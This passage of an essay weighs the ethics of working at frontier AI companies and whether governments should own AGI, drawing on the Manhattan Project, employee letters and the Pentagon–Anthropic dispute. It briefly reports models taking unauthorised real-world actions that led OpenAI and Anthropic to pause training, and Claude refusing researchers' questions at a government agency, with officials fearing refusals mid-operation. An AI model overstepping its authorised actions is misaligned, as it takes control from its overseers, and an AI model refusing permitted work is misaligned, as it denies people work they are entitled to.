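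*Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History republished as *Rotblat Account*, describes what changed Rotblat's mind. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, and he asked to go home. Intelligence officers produced a thick file accusing him of spying. Their chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was going because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

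Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once the German threat had gone. Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

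There is no sign that Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb, and the order to keep quiet prevented it from becoming an example to his colleagues. He was also modest about what leaving proved, writing forty years later, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way" if a similar situation arose.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, was able to explain his reasons publicly. He had researched AI training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked other researchers whether they should put their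 heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions".

Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) argues that giving up the shares protects him from the charge that he stands to make millions. He still owns equity in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't reveal any particular misconduct.

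Two of his former colleagues, neither of whom resigned, publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

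### Taking part so that careful people lead

People who share Coxon's fears may stay because they think someone worse would otherwise build AGI first. The argument is older than Anthropic. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they distrusted its priorities. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

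*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is one of the fullest explanations an employee has given for joining a company that is trying to build AGI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left a grant-making foundation to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thinks AGI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could be the cause. He also writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

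Carlsmith joined anyway, because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. A leading company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as setting good standards for testing dangerous models, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting sensible regulation. He thinks this good outweighs the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, a person whose own work made things better could be right to work there.

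He accepts several of the objections. When so many safety researchers work for one company, fewer are left for governments and nonprofits, and those inside may start to think alike. Outsiders may also take his decision to join as an endorsement. Before joining, he secured the right to publish his views on AI without the company's approval, except when he writes about his own work there. He has kept his right to equity for now, although he recognises that it could bias him.

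The case for joining Anthropic depends on the company being more careful than whoever would take its place. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of the opposite view, which is that Anthropic's leaders have broken or quietly weakened safety commitments and lobbied against strong regulation, so anyone thinking of joining should treat it as an ordinary company in the race. Carlsmith's comparison could still hold if some of these charges are true, since a company can break promises and still be better than its rivals, but it would fail if the difference between them is mostly branding.

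People who take part also need to know when to stop. Rotblat had a clear condition, because a bomb meant to deter Germany had no purpose once Germany stopped building one. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself in an interview quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay, declined to name a level of capability at which he would halt development. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in developing it. In less certain cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve and whether other companies would follow or laugh. This is a sensible way to make a pause effective, but it also makes one company's decision to stop depend on its rivals, which may be waiting for the same reassurance.

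### Building only with legitimate authority

William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams for three years before resigning, used to wonder what he would have done as a physicist in the 1940s. He concluded that choosing whatever seems to have the best consequences is a poor guide for people whose information and judgement may be distorted. He proposed rules instead: builders should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can get for their decisions, and should not impose serious risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit".

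Saunders would also require anyone in a race to have an exit strategy, keep accurate information about rivals, compare the danger of losing with the danger of racing, and seriously try alternatives. Rotblat's experience shows why accurate information about rivals matters. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalls that the Germans, whom he had been racing, had abandoned their project long before he learned that they had.

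Saunders began thinking about these rules while OpenAI was drafting its policy on catastrophic risks. By his account, the first draft didn't say whether the company would release a system it had rated at the highest level of danger, and a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. After employees objected, OpenAI promised not to release such a system unless it first reduced the risk. But the chief executive still decided whether the reduction was enough, and nobody outside the company had a clear role.

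How to obtain broader authority is less clear. A company that answers to "the public" may do whatever is easiest to explain, and Saunders conceded in discussion that his first rule might be too idealistic. Some critics would put more weight on telling people what the models can do, how the company tests them and who makes the decision. Authority also isn't enough on its own. An elected president approved the Manhattan Project, and Rotblat still thought it had lost its justification. Saunders's rules would at least stop a founder from treating confidence in his own judgement as a mandate.

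### The replaceability argument

According to the replaceability argument, refusing to do harmful work achieves little if someone worse would do it instead. The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work, and the strain is hurting his wife and small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory's work will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the research forward faster.

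If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons arrive later. But this conclusion depends on details Williams built into the example, and small changes to them can reverse it.

Suppose George would do 8 units of harm in the job and the enthusiast would do 10. Let q be the chance that the laboratory finds such a replacement, and let r be any further harm that George causes by speeding up competing laboratories. Accepting then does less harm only if:

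8 + r < 10q

In Williams's story, a replacement is certain (q = 1) and George's arrival doesn't prompt rivals to work faster (r = 0), so accepting results in 8 units of harm and refusing in 10. If the chance of a replacement falls below 80%, refusing is better even when r is 0. Refusing is also better, even when a replacement is certain, if George's arrival prompts rivals to work faster and adds more than 2 units of harm.

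AI researchers can't assume that their values of q and r match George's. A company usually hires the candidate it expects to help most, so the next person on the list would probably be a little slower at making its models more powerful. That gives a capabilities researcher a reason to refuse the job, but it gives a safety researcher a reason to accept, because the next candidate might find fewer of the dangers. If the replacement would leave a government testing body to take the job, the public would also lose her work there.

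Unlike George, whose laboratory already existed, founders create a new one, with its own investors and need for customers. They have to argue that other companies would have gone as far and as fast without them, which is hard to believe of Anthropic, since it overtook OpenAI. Coxon told Axios that people in the industry sometimes show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pressing on. Anthropic's defenders can point out that in June 2026 it became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so we can only guess how much it has sped up AI development or helped the case for a pause.

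The argument also tends to spread from one company to the next. OpenAI began partly as a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each new company gave the others another rival to fear. At most one company can be right that it is the most careful, but every company that believes this about itself has a reason to race.

### Integrity and complicity

Williams objected to the idea that George is as responsible for what the enthusiast would do as for what George does himself, though he didn't dispute the arithmetic in the case. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams thought that demanding he drop it because someone else has different plans attacks his integrity, because it treats him as a channel through which other people's projects produce results.

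A critic can answer that George is putting his own conscience ahead of the lives of whoever the weapons kill. This objection is strong when his choice would make a large and certain difference. If refusing meant that a plague would definitely escape, most people would want George to work in the laboratory. But AI researchers can seldom be that sure what refusing would do, and the less certain the benefit of taking part, the weaker the case for asking someone to sacrifice a deep conviction.

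But Williams's argument from integrity doesn't show that everyone should refuse. It implies that a person isn't obliged to do work he finds abhorrent, not that a colleague who finds the same work worthwhile is wrong to do it. Carlsmith and Hubinger have built their careers around making AI safe, so leaving a place where they believe they can do that might violate their own commitments.

Complicity is a stronger reply to the argument that "it's happening anyway". The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. A researcher can't escape responsibility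 for a dangerous model just by showing that the company could have hired someone else.

Whether a person is complicit depends on what they contribute and on whether the shared project is wrong. An engineer who makes a recklessly run factory less likely to explode also helps keep it open, so his position is mixed. The clearest case of complicity at Los Alamos was the scientists who agreed that the project should have stopped but stayed on to protect their careers.

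### Founders, researchers, staff and investors

Thousands of people help to build each AI model, and each can blame someone else. In a 1980 article about government officials, Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that individuals are still responsible, to a degree that depends on what they contributed, what they knew and whether they had a choice. For AI, the useful tests are how much control a person has, how much they know about the danger, and whether they could stop it.

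Founders who still run their companies have the fewest excuses under all of these tests. They help decide what to train and release, they see the results of internal tests, and they can halt the work. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models took unauthorised actions in the real world. OpenAI then started training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The pauses show that a company can stop on its own for a while, so its leaders have some choice, though they can still argue that they would lose their position if they stopped for longer.

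Senior researchers usually can't veto a release, but they know as much as anyone about the danger. If Marks is right that concern grows with seniority, the duty to warn grows with it. Senior researchers are also hard to replace quickly, so a company would struggle to continue as planned if the people who lead its largest training runs left together.

A recruiter or a salesperson has little control and often sees only what the company chooses to share. Leaving may also cost them more relative to their savings, as it would have for George. But ordinary staff can be powerful when they act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. Expecting every employee to resign would be unreasonable, but it is fair to ask them to support colleagues who speak up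 and to refuse to hide evidence.

Investors differ in how much they support and influence an AI company. Someone who buys newly issued shares gives the company money for chips. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner and helps the company only indirectly, by supporting the price at which it can sell new ones. Amazon and Google gave Anthropic capital and also sell it computing power, so they have influence even without ordinary votes. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk, which makes it hard for a professional investor to claim not to have known about it. A nurse whose pension fund tracks an index did not choose the investment and can do little about it.

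Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. In Parfit's example, two gunmen shoot someone at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed. Each gunman is fully to blame for the death. Likewise, a founder's guilt doesn't shrink when the company hires another thousand people.

### Risk imposed on people who never agreed

Scientists have imposed a risk on the whole world before. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with the physicist Arthur Compton, he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hubinger's estimate for AI is over 30,000 times that limit. This suggests how far the industry's idea of a tolerable risk has moved, though the comparison is rough, because physicists could calculate that ignition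 was all but impossible, whereas Hubinger gave a personal judgement about something nobody can calculate.

The main defence of building AGI is that it could do enormous good. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI prevented half of those deaths from the day it arrived, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But with 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AGI prevented every death, that threshold would rise to about 0.7. So the expected benefit may justify building AGI eventually, but it doesn't justify hurrying if extra time makes the technology noticeably safer. Carlsmith doesn't think the benefits currently justify any company developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable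 than people. He defends working at Anthropic by arguing that others are already building it.

Adding up lives also ignores who takes the risk and who gains. A patient with a fatal disease might gladly accept a 10% chance of disaster for the hope of a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old might not. Even a favourable total wouldn't entitle the patient to decide for both of them.

People accept many risks they never individually agreed to. Every driver endangers pedestrians without getting each one's permission. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that such a risk is acceptable when it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive. AGI fails this test for a farmer in Malawi who owns no shares and may never be a customer, but would die in a catastrophe like everyone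 else. Cheap access or a worldwide dividend would make the exchange fairer, but neither could compensate her for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

Literal consent from everyone is impossible, because one refusal among 8.2 billion people would block any project. A more practical approach is to seek consent through politics. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the newsletter came out. Carlsmith supports the right kind of ban but hesitated over the public buy-in condition, because he wasn't sure what it should mean beyond ordinary democratic decisions.

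Ordinary democratic decisions would be a large improvement, but American voters can't consent for Kenyans, and nobody can consent to a danger that companies haven't disclosed. People must also be able to say no, and asking them whether AI development should continue only gives them that power if some institution can slow it down.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They were concerned that AI systems could soon do much of the work of improving AI, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI, though they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

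The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi, relays an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed on the first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. Coxon signed about six weeks before he resigned.

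The signers say competition stops them from slowing down alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, added that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, makes coordination harder.

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whether or not its rival slows down, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down is then worthless without penalties, because each side gains by breaking it. But a company that takes extinction seriously may not want to race alone, since winning could kill its own staff. It would prefer to slow down if it could be sure the others had. Game theorists call this an assurance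 game, and reliable monitoring might be enough to solve it. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, seems to have this version in mind when he writes that coordination becomes possible once people at every company, in China as well as America, can see that the others also want to slow down. If some companies care mainly about winning, monitoring will only reveal that they are cheating, and governments will need penalties as well.

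The letter was a cautious form of collective action. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so most signers took little risk with their employers. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed a more confrontational letter urging their own companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

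Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, thought the statement far too mild. He compared it to engineers who fear that a bridge will collapse but begin by saying how much it could improve the commute. Zvi replied that getting so many important people to sign required vaguer wording. That wording let people with different views of the danger sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

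The letter's statement that nobody can slow down alone also means different things depending on who signs it. A junior engineer is describing a limit on her own power, but a chief executive is partly describing his own decisions, because he could publish more of what his company knows or offer to stop if named rivals did the same. Amodei made his own proposals in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

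The signers had asked the government to build the tools for slowing down. On 4 September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws put the responsibility back on the companies, urging them in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) to work together on pacing development. They said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

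## Whether governments would be better owners

The lawmakers behind that letter could only ask private companies to slow down, whereas a government that owned AGI could order a slowdown. Furendal's democratic arguments rely on governments having this power and, as he recognises, on citizens controlling the state. Ministers, generals or a president would exercise the control rights, so the dispute is largely about how governments behave when they control something powerful, and history offers some evidence on that.

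### Forms of state control

A government with a passive stake collects income and leaves the decisions to the company. It may hold non-voting shares or agree to vote as the board recommends. A voting stake lets it help choose the directors, and a majority of the votes usually lets it replace them. Some governments instead hold a "golden share", which lets them veto certain decisions but pays no income. The US government has held one in U.S. Steel since June 2025.

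A state can also build its own system and leave private companies alone. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights. A public option gives people an alternative to commercial models, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous. A "CERN for AI" would be a similar project run by several countries, and Bostrom thought it would need huge public funding. CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure are several hundred times that, though they cover many years.

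Under full nationalisation, the state takes over the companies or their main assets and makes all the decisions. Kalash thinks democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies, but argues that nationalisation has already begun through subsidies, export controls, government contracts and small shareholdings. India, for example, may take a stake in Sarvam AI, which has received public support. Kalash's definition of nationalisation is too broad, since a small shareholding leaves the main decisions with the company.

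### Proposals for a government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence and that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to work with AI companies as the Pentagon does with defence contractors, rather than seize them outright, and the leading researchers to work at a secure site. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

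The Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched in November 2025, is much more modest. It combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The companies that partner with it remain privately owned.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This goes well beyond CERN, which has never stopped other physicists from building accelerators. To enforce the ban on other developers, inspectors would need access to large data centres everywhere, including in China and the United States.

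Aschenbrenner and the commission want the United States to win the race to AGI, while MAGIC is meant to end it. A government project could therefore be more cautious than today's companies, or much less cautious.

### Reasons to want the state in charge

Most people would have more power over AGI if a government owned it than if a private company did. Voters can remove a president who mishandles AGI, but not a chief executive such as Mark Zuckerberg, and legislators can question officials and cut a project's budget. These powers are limited, because voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once and can't object to decisions that the government keeps secret.

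Governments also don't need to make a profit. In 1997 the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny worked out when this matters for services whose quality no contract can fully specify, such as prisons. A private contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs, even where the cuts do damage that the contract doesn't prohibit. It also has a strong reason to find better methods. Public employees have weaker reasons to do either. The state should therefore run the service when damage from such cuts would be serious and innovation matters little.

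AGI meets only the first condition. A company that skimped on safety testing could cause enormous harm, but innovation also matters, including in safety research. The model's case for state ownership is stronger if AGI is so dangerous that slower progress would be welcome.

But governments have their own reasons to hurry. NASA had no shareholders, yet its managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule. In January 1986, they launched the space shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers had warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. Officials who believed they were racing China to build AGI would be under more pressure.

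The security argument for government ownership is that a state is better than a start-up at keeping out foreign spies, which matters because a stolen copy of a model's weights can't be taken back. A state can vet staff, guard buildings and use its own intelligence agencies. But it can do much of this for private companies too, as it does for defence contractors, and governments also fail to keep secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the design.

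### The state as shareholder and regulator

A government that owned an AI company would also have to judge whether its products were safe. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro studied a similar conflict in 2016, comparing how American public bodies and private firms complied with clean air and drinking water laws. The public bodies broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. One likely reason is that a fine on a public utility takes money from taxpayers or customers, who did nothing wrong. Public managers can also ask politicians to intervene. In many of these cases one level of government was regulating another, whereas the owner and the regulator of a federal AGI project would answer to the same president.

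Kalash proposes keeping the shares away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and giving the company no exemption from liability or competition law and no preference in government contracts. This could work for a passive stake, but it is much harder to apply to a nationalised project, where the government makes the decisions that its regulators would have to punish.

Owning part of a company might also lead a government to rescue it when it is failing. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares the danger with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments bailed out banks they considered too big to fail. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of government support in late 2025 and quickly withdrew it. Altman said the market should deal with OpenAI's mistakes, although the company was asking the White House for grants,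 loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity.

Governments also rescue companies they don't own. The US government held no shares in General Motors before bailing it out in 2009, and it lost roughly $10 billion on the deal. If hospitals and banks depended on one company's AGI, any government would be tempted to save that company. Kalash recommends agreeing on the terms in advance: no automatic rescue, a duty to keep public services running, and a third party that holds essential parts of the model in case the company fails.

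The most serious objection to government ownership is that a government could turn AGI on its opponents. Between 1956 and 1971, under elected presidents, the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups. Its campaign against Martin Luther King included an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. The programme came to light because burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania. It also needed the cooperation of many agents, and a government with AGI could run a similar programme without them.

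*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, warns that a leader could have AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Company executives could do the same, so the warning applies to anyone with sole control of AGI.

### Telephones, dams and atomic energy

The US government took over the country's telephone companies on 1 August 1918, during the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson put them under the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who had wanted public ownership for years. The companies' own managers kept running the network, and the government guaranteed payments to investors. Burleson introduced a charge for connecting a telephone and raised long-distance rates. Several states objected, but the Supreme Court sided with him. In April 1919 operators in New England went on strike for six days because his department wouldn't negotiate over their pay.

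Congress returned the companies on 1 August 1919, almost nine months after the fighting ended, and taxpayers covered a loss of about $13 million. The largest company, AT&T, benefited from rate increases that state regulators might have refused. The public had taken control in name, and had paid for it as both customers and taxpayers. However, one year of emergency management is a poor test of public ownership, and telephones were already a mature technology. Giving AGI back would also be harder, because the government could keep a copy of the weights.

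The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a better example in favour of state ownership. Congress created this federal corporation in 1933 to control floods and sell cheap electricity in a poor region where few farms had any. Franklin Roosevelt wanted its prices to serve as a "yardstick" for judging private utilities. The economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti compared the region with similar places, including some where Congress had considered creating such an authority but never did. They found in 2014 that manufacturing jobs kept growing faster in the valley for decades, even after federal subsidies had fallen. Other regions lost some of what the valley gained, but they estimated that the direct benefits to national productivity exceeded the programme's cost.

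Public ownership didn't make the TVA careful. In 2008 a storage pond at one of its coal plants collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash sludge. The TVA's record still supports a public option that widens access to AI, especially for people whom companies find unprofitable to serve. It is weaker evidence about whether a state laboratory could invent AGI, because engineers already knew how to build dams when the TVA was founded in 1933.

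Atomic energy is the closest precedent. In 1946, Congress chose civilian over military control and gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the United States and the plants that made it. Private companies worked only as contractors. No American company has ever owned a nuclear weapon, and few people think one should.

The commission also used secrecy to protect itself. In a 1947 memo, it told staff to withhold documents about experiments on humans that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Companies could not own nuclear reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because of that conflict.

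The atomic project differs from AGI in two ways. The government had paid for the whole project, so in 1946 it had no shareholders to buy out. Fissile material is also hard to make and can't be copied, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Advanced chips are more like fissile material, since only a few factories can make them. A government that wanted a monopoly on AGI would probably have to control the chips as well as the models.

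### How state-owned firms perform

The economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed the research on privatisation in 2001 and concluded that private firms are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. But Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner pooled studies of water supply and waste collection in 2010 and found no systematic saving from private provision. Weak competition may partly explain the difference, because households usually can't choose between water companies.

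AI companies compete, so private ownership probably makes them more efficient today. That advantage would shrink if one company got far ahead. But a more efficient developer also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, and none of these studies measures the risk of catastrophe.

### The government's shares in Intel

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel has made a large paper profit, but it is more useful as evidence about control. The government paid with grants it had awarded but not yet paid out, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). It received no board seat or special right to information, according to Washington Technology's *The government's 'passive' Intel stake heightens their commitment to each other* (2025).

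Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the terms. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board doesn't recommend. It can vote freely only where the law requires it or where a proposal would breach the deal or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It also received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its business making chips for outside customers falls below 51%. The warrants make selling that business more expensive for Intel's other shareholders, which gives the government some influence over strategy without a vote.

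Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports the results of the shareholders' meeting in May. It doesn't list the government's votes separately, but they can't have changed any result. A proposal to stop the same person from being both chair and chief executive lost by 2.84 billion votes to 380 million. The government was due to receive at most 433 million shares, so the proposal would have lost even if the government had switched all its votes from against to for.

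Shareholders also rejected a request for a report on Intel's exposure to China. Trump had demanded in August 2025, two weeks before the deal, that Intel's chief executive resign over his Chinese business ties. Yet the agreement would normally have obliged the government to oppose the report if the board did. The passive stake therefore gave Intel's managers a large shareholder that would usually vote with them, while Trump's pressure on them came from his power as president. Intel warned investors that the government also has substantial power over the laws that affect the company, and that foreign governments might impose extra rules because of the stake. That is a serious risk, since 76% of Intel's 2024 revenue came from abroad. An AGI company that was partly American-owned by law could face the same distrust from foreign governments.

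### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 suggests what government control of AI might mean in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use the model for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

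The government argues that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said the company had suggested that the Pentagon call it in real time to request an exception. Officials also feared that a model might refuse an order mid-battle. The Pentagon was defending its right to decide, since it has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes.

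Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But he said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written for. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery.

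On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

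The courts have disagreed about why the government designated Anthropic a risk. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She pointed out that the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael told Amodei the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority found it reasonable to fear a refusal during operations, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It also held that this law doesn't require malicious intent.

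The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic said in public. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is sympathetic to Anthropic, says this conflicts with Lin's findings and adds that the company had since fixed the problem at the agency. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

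The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic also forbids battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The facts Lin treated as undisputed include only the two limits.

If the government had owned Claude, this dispute would have been between officials. They could have removed the limits whenever they liked, and the public might never have heard about it. A government scientist who objected would have had less legal protection than Anthropic, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

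Supporters of state control can reply that nobody elected Amodei. Another chief executive might refuse a use of AI that most voters want, or agree to one they would hate. Private ownership also did little to rule out the disputed uses, since Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. A law against mass surveillance by AI would protect Americans better than one company's terms of service, and it would bind the government whoever owned the model.

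### Evidence that could settle the question

Governments already hold shares and vetoes in many companies, so researchers could study how they use them. Norway's wealth fund makes this easy by publishing its votes five days before each shareholders' meeting. In November 2025 it announced that it would oppose Tesla's pay package for Elon Musk. If the US government disclosed its votes in the same way, citizens could see whether the government ever accepted a lower share price for the sake of public safety.

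One early example is the U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets President Trump veto some of the company's decisions. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision after the commerce secretary said that Trump would use his veto. The government had put local jobs ahead of the company's profits, which is what many supporters of public ownership want. But saving a steel plant benefits a politician in a way that delaying a popular AI model may not.

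Other evidence would bear more directly on AGI. The government's conflict of interest as both shareholder and regulator would look manageable if regulators investigated companies it partly owns as readily as their competitors, but not if those companies began to win contracts on easier terms. It would be better evidence still if a public laboratory, with an election approaching, delayed its own model after the model failed a safety test.

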